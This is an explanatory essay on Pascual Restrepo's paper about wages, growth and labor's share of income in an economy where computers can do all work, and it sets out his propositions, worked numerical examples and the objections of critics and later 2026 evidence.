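# Pascual Restrepo's "We Won't Be Missed": work, wages and growth in an economy with AGI

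## The paper and the two assumptions it starts from

*We Won't be Missed* (2025) is a theoretical paper by Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who has long written about automation with Daron Acemoglu of MIT. Restrepo asks what happens to wages and growth in the long run if computers become able to do every kind of valuable work and the supply of computing power keeps growing. He concludes that growth comes to depend on computing power, that the cost of replacing people with computing power limits their pay, and that labor's share of national income goes to zero. The title comes from his closing remark that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but nobody would miss them in the economy he describes.

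Restrepo derives eleven propositions from a small set of assumptions. He doesn't estimate anything from data or predict when such computers will arrive. Anyone who disagrees with him therefore has to dispute the assumptions, as his critics have mostly done, or find an error in the derivation.

### From workshop draft to book chapter

Restrepo wrote the paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) and presented it at the NBER's Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, held at Stanford on September 18–19, 2025. His workshop draft is dated July 4, 2025. Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Erik Brynjolfsson organized the workshop, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft funded it. His three discussants wrote *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), which is the most detailed published response to the model's assumptions.

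The revised version is dated October 22, 2025, and the NBER issued it as Working Paper 34423. Restrepo changed the subtitle from "Work and Growth in the Era of AGI" to "Work and Growth in the AGI World" and renamed "accessory" work "supplementary" work. The discussants still use the older title and term. The two premises are worded identically in both versions.

The paper is also chapter 9 of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), a University of Chicago Press book of sixteen studies edited by Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek. A bookseller gives the hardback's publication date as September 21, 2026, and the bibliographic database IDEAS lists a 2026 first edition. Neither record confirms that copies went on sale that day, and the NBER's page for the chapter still labels the text a preliminary draft.

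In a note on the first page, Restrepo discloses that since May 9, 2025 he has sat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. An AI company has an interest in how economists describe the effects of its products. Anyone can check the proofs, so the disclosure matters most for the choice of assumptions.

### Work as a list of tasks

Restrepo builds on "task models", in which economists break production into tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published an influential version in 2003. Acemoglu and Autor published another in 2011, and Acemoglu and Restrepo published their own in 2018. For the focus on AGI, Restrepo points to "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" (2024) by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and in the July draft he says that work by Korinek and his collaborators influenced his thinking.

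One equation describes every task:

X = L + Q/α

X is the quantity of the task that gets done. L is the human labor used, measured so that one person does one unit of work per period. Q is the compute used, meaning the computations machines perform per unit of time. The computing requirement α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work on that task. If α is 100 for bookkeeping, five bookkeepers and 300 units of compute deliver 5 + 300/100 = 8 units of bookkeeping. If one bookkeeper leaves and the firm adds 100 units of compute, the total is still 8. When computers cannot do a task at all, α is infinite, so Q/α is zero and only people can supply the work.

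Total output Y is a function F of the quantities of all the tasks. Restrepo leaves the form of F open, but he requires that more of any task raises output, that the gain from adding more of a single task does not increase as its quantity grows, and that F has constant returns to scale, so that doubling every task doubles output. For example, suppose an economy has two tasks and its output is the square root of their product. Four units of the first task and nine of the second yield 6 units of output. Doubling both tasks raises output to 12, while doubling only the first raises it to about 8.5.

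People differ in skill, and each skill covers a separate set of tasks. A nurse can switch between nursing tasks but cannot take up welding. Compute can go to any task for which α is finite, limited only by the economy's total stock of compute. Markets are competitive, so labor and compute go wherever they raise output most, and employers pay for each at its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit.

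Thompson and colleagues object to constant returns. Labor and compute are the only inputs in the model, so output doubles when both double, even if the supply of land or rare earth minerals stays the same. In a real economy, such materials could still hold growth back. They also note that F combines technology with consumers' preferences, since "output" here means whatever people value. People shift their spending toward healthcare, education and entertainment as they grow richer, and a function with constant returns can't capture that shift. Both objections also apply to several later steps where Restrepo relies on constant returns.

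### Premise 1: every task becomes possible for computers

Restrepo first assumes that the economy develops AGI. Formally, for every task, α becomes finite by some date and then settles at a positive number. The date can differ from task to task.

AGI in this sense is the knowledge of how to turn compute into any kind of useful work. An economy could have this knowledge and still have far too few chips to make much use of it. Restrepo's definition does not require systems that improve themselves or far exceed human intelligence.

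A task that computers can do may still not be worth automating. Suppose that replicating an hour of a hairdresser's work takes one million units of compute, and that a unit of compute costs a tenth of a cent. The automated hour then costs $1,000. If a hairdresser charges $30, nobody will automate the haircut, and the compute will go to some task where it saves more. Premise 1 still holds, because one million is a finite number. Much of the paper's later argument about pay depends on this distinction between what computers can do and what it costs to have them do it.

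Restrepo covers physical work by assuming that computer systems can control whatever machinery a task needs. For these tasks, he reinterprets Q as a bundle of compute and energy. Robots are not a separate input, so the bundle must also include the cost of building and maintaining them. This is a considerable simplification for construction or farm work. He assigns a high but finite α to work that seems to require a human, such as therapy.

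### Premise 2: compute grows without bound

The second assumption is that the economy's total compute is finite at each moment but grows without limit over time. Restrepo does not model where this growth comes from. He motivates the assumption with the historical growth of compute, measured in flops, the number of arithmetic operations that all the computers in the economy could perform per second. By his figures, the total rose from 10^15 in 1980 to 10^18 in 2007 and is about 10^21 now, though this last figure is already out of date because it rests on a count of specialized chips from early 2023. For the long run, he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10^54. A human brain, on the estimates he uses, performs between 10^16 and 10^18 flops, so 10^21 is equivalent to between one thousand and one hundred thousand brains.

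Compute can't physically grow without bound, and Restrepo mentions a limit far above today's level. He also says that his results only require compute to become "sufficiently large". If compute grows slowly, his long-run economy will arrive later, perhaps much later, but his propositions will still hold. To undermine them, a critic has to show that compute might stop growing while it is still too scarce to do the work.

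### The evidence on chips and costs

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as it has, because progress in chips has slowed. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. The graphics chips that run most AI have kept improving for longer, but the discussants think these chips face the same physical limits as transistors approach the size of atoms.

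Total capacity has nonetheless kept growing fast. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Li estimates that AI computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year and the capacity to run AI agents 4.6-fold. Restrepo's figures for 1980–2007, which cover all computers and not just AI chips, imply growth of about 29% a year. Growth has slowed from its peak, though. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

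These figures do not refute the point about chips, because firms can add capacity by buying more chips as well as better ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. It shipped about 65% more chips, and computing power per chip rose by roughly 21%. Most of the growth therefore came from additional chips, which somebody had to pay for.

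The discussants also argue that returns to compute diminish steeply. They cite ARC-AGI-2, a test in which systems must work out the rules of unfamiliar visual puzzles. In August 2025 the best AI score was 16%, against a human average of 62%, even though the cost per task had risen more than a thousandfold. That example is now out of date. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the top entry in the competition scored 91.25% on the test's private puzzles in the results of December 4, 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. The winning programs are open source and can run offline, so better methods seem to explain much of the gain. In the model's terms, α fell, which is compatible with diminishing returns to compute for any given method. Thompson and colleagues themselves say that better algorithms can substitute for compute, though they expect algorithms to reach theoretical limits eventually.

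Automating a task can remain expensive even after a machine can do it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, in September 2026 at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The discussants' main evidence for persistent high costs is a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision systems can already do, in which Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated that employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Halving a cost every year for twenty years divides it by about one million, so the cost gap must be enormous for some of these tasks.

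Costs in one part of AI are falling much faster than that. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Across the benchmarks, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a millionfold gap closes in under five and a half years instead of twenty. The decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years after a score is first reached, and at that slower rate the gap would take about nine years to close.

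These rates don't apply directly to the tasks that Svanberg and colleagues studied, because the price of a correct exam answer leaves out the cost of fitting a system into a workplace, checking its output and dealing with its errors. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Nils Lehr, an economist who has written with Restrepo, commented under their article that AI companies are running losses, so part of the price decline may be a subsidy from investors. The new figures make "decades" look too pessimistic for work done mainly by thinking at a screen, but they are much weaker evidence about tasks that need cameras, machinery or people on site.

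### Why the production of compute needs a model

Thompson and colleagues end by urging economists to "endogenize" compute, or explain its growth inside the model instead of assuming it. Compute has grown rapidly since they wrote, but their point still holds because that growth depends on investment that could change. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected in *AI data centers* that capital spending at five large cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI also puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year and thinks a faster buildout would require dramatic changes in the economy. But there is also pressure to build faster, because demand for compute appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Sevilla (2026) in *Is a compute crunch coming?*

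The assumption depends partly on how much compute costs to build. Suppose a unit of compute yields 1 unit of output a year and costs 2 units to build, and a fifth of the stock wears out each year. Owners then spend 0.4 units of output a year on replacement for each unit of compute, which leaves 0.6 to pay for expansion. If the cost of building rises to 5, because chip progress has stalled or a raw material has become scarce, replacement takes the whole yield and leaves nothing for expansion. Compute then levels off, at an amount that depends on how much of their other income people are willing to invest in chips.

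Thompson and colleagues warn that the economy could converge to an equilibrium "in which compute remains bounded". Premise 1 could then be true and Premise 2 false, and people would still do much of the work that computers could do, because there would never be enough compute to automate it.

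## Bottleneck work and supplementary work

If both premises hold, computers can do every task and there is more compute each year, but the economy still has to choose where that compute goes. To explain how it chooses, Restrepo divides all work into two kinds, according to what happens to a task as total output grows without limit.

### The two definitions

Let X(ω) be the quantity of a task ω, and F_ω its marginal product. Restrepo calls the task a bottleneck if, along every path on which output is unbounded, X(ω) or F_ω is also unbounded. He calls it supplementary if output is unbounded along at least one path on which X(ω) and F_ω both stay bounded. Each definition is the negation of the other, so every task fits exactly one.

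An economy can't keep growing unless the amount of a bottleneck task, or the value of an extra unit of it, keeps rising. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed, and its price limited, while everything else expands. Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include food and shelter, energy, infrastructure, science, logistics and national security. His examples of supplementary work include arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support and academic economics. He offers these lists only as illustrations, and some entries look arbitrary. For example, he counts policing as a bottleneck but the work of the courts as supplementary.

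In Restrepo's model, work is supplementary, rather than a bottleneck, only if its value stays limited even when almost none of it remains. This fits his informal test, that people would not see a cut in its supply as an absolute crisis. The condition depends on constant returns to scale. Without that assumption, food could count as supplementary even though everyone would starve without it, because people can eat only so much, and a rich society could stop expanding its food supply, pay a modest price for it and keep growing in other ways. Under constant returns, a marginal product depends only on the proportions between tasks, so holding food fixed while all other work grows a thousandfold has the same effect on its value as cutting food to a thousandth and leaving the rest unchanged.

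The vocabulary caused trouble at the workshop, where Restrepo's slides still called supplementary work "accessory". In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin disagree about the term "bottleneck". Andrey Fradkin, who attended the workshop, reports that one of the key comments was to rename it, but Restrepo kept the word. Participants used it for a step in today's processes that AI cannot complete by itself, such as supplying a bank account number, while Restrepo uses it for the tasks that computers are certain to take on.

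### Why supplementary work needs a ceiling on its value

Seth Benzell suggests a shortcut based on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily users switch from one input to another when their relative price changes. He classifies tasks with an elasticity of one or less as bottlenecks and tasks with a higher elasticity as accessory.

The shortcut does not follow from the definitions. If the elasticity is a constant σ, a task's marginal product is proportional to (F/X)^(1/σ), where F is output and X is the quantity of the task. If X is fixed, the marginal product grows without limit as output does, for any finite σ. A higher σ only slows the growth. Benzell's dividing line of one matters for income shares, since above it the fixed task's share shrinks toward zero. But Restrepo's definition concerns the task's price, which still rises without limit.

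Two small economies show the difference. In the first, output is (√X1 + √X2)², which has a constant elasticity of substitution of 2. In the second, output is X1 + X1·X2/(X1 + X2). Both have constant returns to scale. In the table, task 2 stays at one unit while task 1 grows.

| Units of task 1 | Value of one more unit of task 2, first economy | Value of one more unit of task 2, second economy |
|---|---|---|
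| 100 | 11 | 0.980 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 0.9998 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 0.999998 |

In the second economy, the marginal product of task 2 is (X1/(X1 + X2))². This never exceeds 1, so task 2 is supplementary. Task 1 is a bottleneck because total output is always less than twice X1, so output cannot keep growing unless X1 grows.

Suppose the computing requirement α is 1 for task 1 and 4 for task 2, and one person does task 2. In the second economy, a unit of compute adds at least 1 to output in task 1 but at most 0.25 in task 2, where it supplies only a quarter of a unit. Compute therefore never moves into task 2, however much of it there is, and the person keeps the task at a wage near 1, well below the cap of 4 set by the cost of replacing them. In the first economy, compute starts doing task 2 alongside the person once task 1 passes 16 units. At 16 units, one more unit of task 2 adds 5 to output,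 the same as four more units of compute in task 1. Beyond that point, those four units would add more in task 2.

Work stays with humans only if its value is limited and replacing them takes enough compute. If α for task 2 were 0.5, a unit of compute would supply two units of the task, worth nearly 2 in a large economy, and the task would be automated despite the ceiling on its value.

Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in the *Fortune* article *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* that most human work will escape automation because it isn't important enough. Restrepo only raises the possibility that much of today's work will escape automation. He does not estimate how many tasks are supplementary, and in the constant-elasticity functions that economists use most often, no task is supplementary unless the tasks are perfect substitutes.

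### Why the economy automates every bottleneck

Restrepo's Proposition 1 states that the economy eventually automates all bottlenecks but may leave some supplementary work to people. The proof has four steps.

1. Output grows without limit. Suppose the economy splits its compute equally among all tasks. Under constant returns, this crude plan yields at least a fixed multiple of total compute Q. In the second economy above, with requirements of 1 and 4, it yields at least 0.6Q. The best plan does at least as well, so output rises without limit as Q does.
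2. Take any bottleneck task. Since output is unbounded, the definition implies that the task's quantity or its marginal product is unbounded too.
3. If the quantity is unbounded, people cannot be supplying all of it, because their number is fixed. Computers must supply some.
4. If the marginal product is unbounded, compare it with what compute earns elsewhere. Once every α has settled, more compute cannot raise the value of a further unit, because returns diminish. Moving one unit of compute into the task adds F_ω/α to output. Since α is finite and F_ω has no limit, this gain eventually exceeds the loss elsewhere, and an economy that maximizes output makes the move.

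With supplementary work, the quantity and the marginal product can both stay bounded, so neither of the last two steps has to apply.

The third step would fail if the number of workers grew without limit. Fradkin mentions that AGI might make it cheap to raise more people, a possibility Restrepo leaves out.

"Automate" here means that computers do some of the task, and people may go on working beside them. Fradkin asks what a person would do in an automated chip factory and doubts that anyone there would add more than they cost. The equation X = L + Q/α rules out this worry by assumption, since every worker adds to the total.

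### Why comparative advantage does not keep computers out

David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage explains why two countries gain from trade even when one is better at everything: each can specialize in what it is relatively best at. Restrepo asks why, by the same logic, AI shouldn't make all the bread and people all the wine.

Suppose output is the square root of bread times wine. One unit of compute makes one unit of bread, ten units make one of wine, and each of 100 people can make one unit of either. With between 100 and 1,000 units of compute, output is highest when compute makes all the bread and people make all the wine. With 10,000 units, this division yields 10,000 of bread, 100 of wine and an output of 1,000. If 4,500 units of compute switch to wine, the economy makes 5,500 of bread and 550 of wine, and output rises to about 1,739. As compute grows beyond 1,000 units,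 the economy loses more output by leaving all the wine to people.

Comparative advantage still determines where people work. All 100 people keep making wine, because each of them saves ten units of compute there and only one in bread. Restrepo notes that Ricardo's example with two countries and two goods requires only one country to specialize. A large enough country makes both goods, and in this economy AI corresponds to the large country.

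### Work that people value because a person does it

The proof needs a finite α for every task, which is hardest to accept when customers want a human. Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for any shortfall in quality. He asks whether a patient would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from better medical care because it lacked "the human touch". If the argument holds, a preference for people makes α larger but still finite.

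The argument holds best when people want a result, such as relief from anxiety or a cured child, and is much weaker when a person's involvement is part of what they are buying. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom people watch for their struggle and achievement. A faster machine does not supply more of either. Benzell's example is the *pidyon haben*, in which Jewish parents redeem a firstborn son by paying five silver pieces to a kohen, a member of the priestly family. Fradkin suggests that a virtual kohen could collect the money, and Benzell answers that a human rabbi would decide whether the payment counted. Fradkin later concedes that where people demand a human, a computer could do the job only by deceiving them.

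These cases contradict Premise 1 as Restrepo states it. They may not change his conclusions, because a task that only people can do may still be supplementary. For example, the number of silver pieces is fixed, so Benzell's payment keeps up with a growing economy only if silver becomes more valuable or more firstborn sons are born.

Restrepo makes a similar argument about art and sport on his last slide. He accepts that all their value comes from watching humans perform, but doubts that such work is a bottleneck that computers can never do. Human performers compete with AI-generated entertainment, and he finds it hard to think of anything with cultural value that growth depends on. "Tom Brady would be a poor Colombian", he writes, meaning that the American football star owes his income to a culture that happens to prize his sport. Even if everyone valued some art infinitely, it would provide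 growing wages only "for a select few". That last point is about how income is divided among workers. If a few performers earned more and more, labor's total income could keep growing even though most people's pay stagnated.

### A weaker definition of AGI

Thompson and colleagues think the model can still work despite their objection. They propose that an economy has AGI if computers can do some subset of tasks with finite compute, and if doing more and more of those tasks makes output grow without limit. Athletes could then remain irreplaceable without limiting growth.

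To show that this is possible, they describe an economy with total output Y, where a task done in quantity X contributes K(X/Y) and the contributions always sum to one. K is an increasing, concave function with a finite slope at zero. If K(z) = 2z/(1 + z), for instance, a single task can drive growth forever while the value of one more unit of any other task approaches 4. All tasks are supplementary here. With a constant elasticity of substitution above one, K has an infinite slope at zero, so there is no ceiling on the value of one more unit.

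Their definition guarantees growth, but Restrepo's other results require an extra condition. Suppose output is the square root of the product of X1 and X2, computers can do only task 1, and only people can do task 2. Output grows without limit as task 1 expands, so the economy has AGI in the weaker sense. Yet workers still receive half of all income, and their wages rise with output. The discussants mention a bounded marginal product for human tasks when they introduce the idea, but leave it out of the definition.

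### Whether richer people will want more human work

The discussants' point that demand shifts toward healthcare, education and entertainment as people grow richer is especially strong here, because a person is often part of what customers buy. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, builds a rival account on this shift in his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, which doesn't mention Restrepo. He expects spending to move into a "relational sector", where human involvement is part of a product's value. He relies on a 2021 study by Danial Lashkari, one of Restrepo's discussants, with Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri. They attributed more than 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes, and the rest mostly to changing prices. Imas accepts that labor's share of income may fall, but not that it will reach zero.

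Some of Imas's evidence comes from an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-generated print by 21%. Imas later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, which does not match the figure in his essay. In either version, the experiment measures preferences at today's incomes and cannot show that the premium would keep rising as machine-made goods multiplied. Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, observes in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* that people still do many jobs that existing technology could have automated long ago. Supplementary work would also fit that pattern.

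In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, shows how a mild preference for human work could lead people to spend most of their money on it. He supposes that a person's well-being is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is machine-made goods and L is human services. Another unit of human services never adds more than 1 to well-being. But with L at 1, human services take about 52% of spending when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10, because people have almost all the machine-made goods they could want. Restrepo's definitions cannot classify either good, because they concern unlimited output and well-being here can never exceed 11. His assumption of constant returns also rules out this kind of satiation.

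Trammell still expects labor's share to fall toward zero, partly because people keep inventing new things to buy. He told Patel that a Mongolian of the distant past might have predicted that wealthy descendants would tire of horses, yogurt and yurts and spend all their money on singers. Instead, people found other things to buy, and US wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of GDP. Consuming human services also takes time, and in an example from Forethought's essay, people stop consuming them altogether, even when they are free, once machine-made experiences are good enough.

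Imas considers performers too narrow a comparison. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. But much of that work produces results that people might accept from a machine. Imas gives the example of a doctor whose every task is automated except delivering the diagnosis and offering support. He told Patel that nobody has the data to say how much patients would pay to keep the doctor.

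### Human verification as a lasting bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, answer Restrepo by name and conclude that "humans will indeed be missed". They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as compute and knowledge accumulate, with the cost of verifying the output, which depends on scarce human time and experience. As the gap widens, companies find it profitable to deploy AI agents whose work nobody can check. Measured output rises, but some of it is what Catalini, Hui and Wu call counterfeit utility, which uses resources without giving people what they intended. In their view, people therefore direct the machines, check the results and take responsibility for failures, rather than retreating into supplementary work.

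In Restrepo's terms, verification would be a bottleneck with an infinite α. The dispute is therefore about Premise 1, since Proposition 1 would apply to verification once computers could do it with any finite amount of compute. Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks. That is a good reason to distrust such checks, but it does not show that more compute or a different method could never solve the problem. They also expect experts to turn their own experience into training data for their replacements, which would reduce the need for human checkers. Liability may be harder to hand over to AI, because someone has to answer for the losses when an AI system fails. Who can do so depends on the law, much as it depends on the rabbi in Benzell's example.

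## How wages are set by the cost of computing

Once computers can do a task, an employer will pay a person no more than the compute needed to replace them would cost. Restrepo turns this idea into a formula for wages, which is easiest to follow in an economy with two tasks. Output is Y = √(X1·X2), and both tasks are bottlenecks. Replacing one worker takes 1 unit of compute in task 1 and 4 units in task 2, so α1 = 1 and α2 = 4. Each task has 100 workers, who cannot switch to the other.

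Before any compute exists, output is √(100 × 100) = 100. One more worker in either task would add 0.5, so each worker earns 0.5 and wages account for all of output.

### Counting workers in units of compute

Restrepo values each skill by the compute it saves. He defines a skill's compute-equivalent units (CEU) as the compute needed to replace a worker in the most compute-hungry task that the skill covers:

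CEU(s) = the largest α among the tasks that skill s covers

Suppose an accountant can keep books, where α is 100, or investigate fraud, where α is 1,000. The accountant's CEU is 1,000, because in the long run a competitive market moves people to the tasks where they free the most compute. In the two-task economy, workers with each skill can do only one task, so their CEUs are 1 and 4.

Proposition 2 gives total output in the long run. When all work is a bottleneck, the derivation takes four steps.

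1. Computers eventually do part of every task, by Proposition 1. Multiplying X = L + Q/α by α gives αX = αL + Q, so each worker in a task counts as α units of compute.
2. Compute can go to any task. The economy can therefore treat its compute and its workers as one pool, equal to Q plus the sum of αL over all tasks, and divide the pool in whatever way yields the most.
3. Under constant returns, doubling the pool doubles every task and so doubles output. Output is therefore a fixed multiple of the pool. Restrepo calls this multiple A.
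4. The pool is largest when people work where they count for the most, which is their CEU.

If H(s) is the number of people with skill s, the result is

Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU(s)·H(s))

In the example, the workers count as 100 × 1 + 100 × 4 = 500 units of compute, which makes the total pool Q + 500. The best plan gives half the pool to each task, so X1 is (Q + 500)/2 and X2 is (Q + 500)/8. Output is (Q + 500)/4, so A is 1/4. The formula applies when Q is at least 300. Below that, half the pool is less than the 400 units that the workers in task 2 represent, so all the compute goes to task 1.

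Before this point, more compute makes the workers in task 2 more valuable. Afterwards, the contributions of compute and labor add up, so another worker adds the same amount to output whether the economy has 300 units of compute or 300 million.

### What each worker earns

Employers pay workers their marginal product, so wages follow from the formula for output. By Proposition 4, the wage for skill s settles at A × CEU(s). This is 0.25 in task 1 and 1 in task 2, so the total wage bill is 25 + 100 = 125. Workers as a group earn a quarter more than before AGI, but pay in task 1 has halved.

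On Benzell and Fradkin's podcast, Benzell compares the losers to a whaler whose friend invents the oil well. The whaler would be no worse off if oil were the only good, but when people also want other things, the price of oil collapses and ruins him.

Some skills may remain in supplementary work that computers never take over. Workers with these skills earn less than A × CEU(s), since compute would be cheaper at any higher wage. Restrepo explains that so many people already do this work that their low pay leaves no reason to automate it. In the general version of Proposition 2, these workers' contribution is a separate term that does not grow with compute.

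People often ask why anyone would hire them if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), Trammell answers that under constant returns to scale, a kilowatt-hour would produce a lot of valuable goods, so its owner could charge a high price for it. The two-task economy supports this answer. If better algorithms halve both computing requirements, to 0.5 and 2, each worker saves half as much compute. But each unit of compute now produces twice as much, so A doubles to 1/2 and wages remain 0.25 and 1. If only α2 falls, from 4 to 1, the first wage rises and the second falls, both to 0.5. Wages here depend on the ratio between the two requirements, so people lose when the compute required for their own work falls faster than the compute required for other work.

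A positive wage can still be too low to live on, because the ratio may be extreme. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, starts from the observation that machines need far more computation for movement and perception, which people find easy, than for reasoning. Restrepo's α already differs from task to task, though Bara presents unequal requirements as a departure from Restrepo. In Bara's example, replacing an hour of human work takes 10^14 operations for cognitive work and 10^21 for physical work. Output is again the square root of the product of the amounts of cognitive and physical work.

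With these figures, Restrepo's formula gives a long-run wage of about 1,580 for an hour of physical work, up from 0.5 before automation. Anyone who could do only cognitive work would earn about one three-thousandth of the old wage. Bara calls the figures rough estimates, and a smaller gap would reduce both changes. If compute grew by 22% a year, as Bara assumes, it would start to be used for physical work after about 92 years. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, as Li estimated for AI computing capacity, that would take about 19 years.

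### Smooth and sudden transitions

These wages apply in the long run, but during the transition, wages depend on whether the economy is short of compute or of algorithms. Restrepo analyzes the two extremes in Propositions 7 and 8, assuming that all work is a bottleneck and that more compute in one area makes labor elsewhere more valuable.

In the first case, computers can already do both tasks, but compute accumulates slowly. It goes to task 1 first, because one unit replaces a whole worker there but only a quarter of a worker in task 2. As compute grows from 0 to 300 units, the wage in task 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the wage in task 2 rises from 0.5 to 1. With 125 units, for example, the wages are 0.33 and 0.75, and the wage bill is 108. Beyond 300 units, compute enters task 2 as well, and both wages stay constant. Total wages never fall along such a path.

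Workers who can change tasks do better. Suppose all 200 workers can do either task. As compute grows to 200 units, they gradually leave task 1, and their wage stays at 0.5. The wage then rises to 1 at 800 units and stays there. In Restrepo's general case, the wage can fall while workers are changing tasks, at the same rate as the value of compute. Computers take over each skill's tasks in order, starting with the one that needs the least compute.

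In the second case, compute is abundant, and computers take over a task as soon as someone finds a method for it. Suppose the economy has 1,500 units of compute, workers cannot switch, and the method for task 1 arrives first.

| Stage | Output | Wage in task 1 | Wage in task 2 | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers can do neither task | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Computers can do task 1 | 400 | 0.125 | 2 | 212.5 |
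| Computers can do both tasks | 500 | 0.25 | 1 | 125 |

Workers in task 2 earn a large premium while only they can do it, and lose half their pay when the second method becomes available. Output then rises by 100, but compute now has a second use, so its value doubles and its owners' income rises from 187.5 to 375. Workers receive the rest of the output, so their income falls by 87.5.

Luck determines who gets the premium. If the method for task 2 had come first, the workers in task 1 would have earned 1.09 and those in task 2 only 0.23. In his July draft, Restrepo writes that this kind of transition would feel "uncertain and even unfair", and he asks whether deploying the technology gradually would help.

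As printed, Propositions 7 and 8 omit the factor A from the limit of total wages. In the example, the printed formula would give 500, but the correct limit, which follows from Restrepo's proof, is A × 500 = 125.

Thompson and colleagues expect limited compute to hold back the automation of some tasks and missing capabilities to hold back others. Restrepo likewise treats the two cases as extremes. In his workshop slides, he suggests that a few very valuable uses of AI, such as scientific research, could absorb so much compute that little remains to replace people elsewhere, which is one reason the transition might be smooth.

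### The no-AGI zone

Although some workers lose, Restrepo proves in Proposition 6 that total wages never fall below their level in an economy without AGI or compute. He claimed this only for the long run in the July version, then extended it to every point in the transition in October.

Restrepo asks what would happen if a small, representative group of workers moved to a "no-AGI zone" and produced everything as people did before AGI. Suppose 10 workers leave each of two tasks that computers can now do. In the zone they produce √(10 × 10) = 10. The rest of the economy loses their marginal products, which are 10 × 0.25 + 10 × 1 = 12.5. In a competitive economy that already gets the most out of its resources, no such move can raise output. The group must therefore earn at least as much outside the zone as it could produce inside. Because the group is representative, the same holds for workers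 as a whole.

But the zone would not help the people whose pay has halved. The workers from task 1 would produce nothing by themselves, since output needs both tasks. Ten of them could recruit ten workers from task 2 only by paying the wage of 1 that those workers earn outside, which would use up all 10 units the twenty produced together.

The workers in task 2 gain 50 in total and those in task 1 lose 25, so the winners could compensate the losers. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) reach a similar conclusion about new technology in general. They find that average wages will rise if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, which they say the data support. The working-paper version adds the condition that competition between firms must not weaken. They also find that some groups may lose, but that all workers can gain if people can choose their occupations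 freely or if the winners share with the losers. In the version of the example where all 200 workers can do either task, everyone's wage doubles.

Fradkin calls the idea that people could recreate their own economy "a ridiculous argument". He thinks higher wages follow almost automatically in a model where the machines produce what humans want, and that nobody seriously worries about a future of limitless wealth and perfectly controlled AI. He objects to the assumptions, since the conclusion follows from them.

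Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo compares wages under AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute at all, while today's economy has already automated some of its work. They think workers may not benefit from moving from partial to full automation. They cite research by David Autor and Thompson, who found that wages have historically fallen when automation mainly took over workers' most expert tasks.

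The example supports them. When computers can do only task 1, the wage bill is 212.5, and it falls by 41%, to 125, when they can do both. Proposition 6 still holds despite this fall, because 125 is more than 100. If a shortage of compute were the only constraint, total wages would not fall from today's level either. The proposition therefore doesn't establish whether today's workers would gain, because that depends on which constraint holds as computers become able to do the remaining tasks.

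Thompson and colleagues also doubt that employers would keep paying workers their marginal product. If the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power, they could change how the economy distributes income, and workers might receive less than the formulas imply.

### When AI competes for land and tools

The argument for the zone also assumes that people don't need any resources that the AI economy needs. Benzell compares this to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest, take some wood and make a knife, but a powerful AI might need the wood first. Thompson and colleagues' objection about land and rare earth minerals applies here too.

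Adding land to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose output is the square root of the product of the old output and 100 units of land. Before AGI, total output is 100, with workers and landowners each receiving 50. With 2,000 units of compute and both tasks open to computers, output is 250. Landowners receive 125, the owners of compute 100 and workers only 25. As compute grows further, wages fall toward zero.

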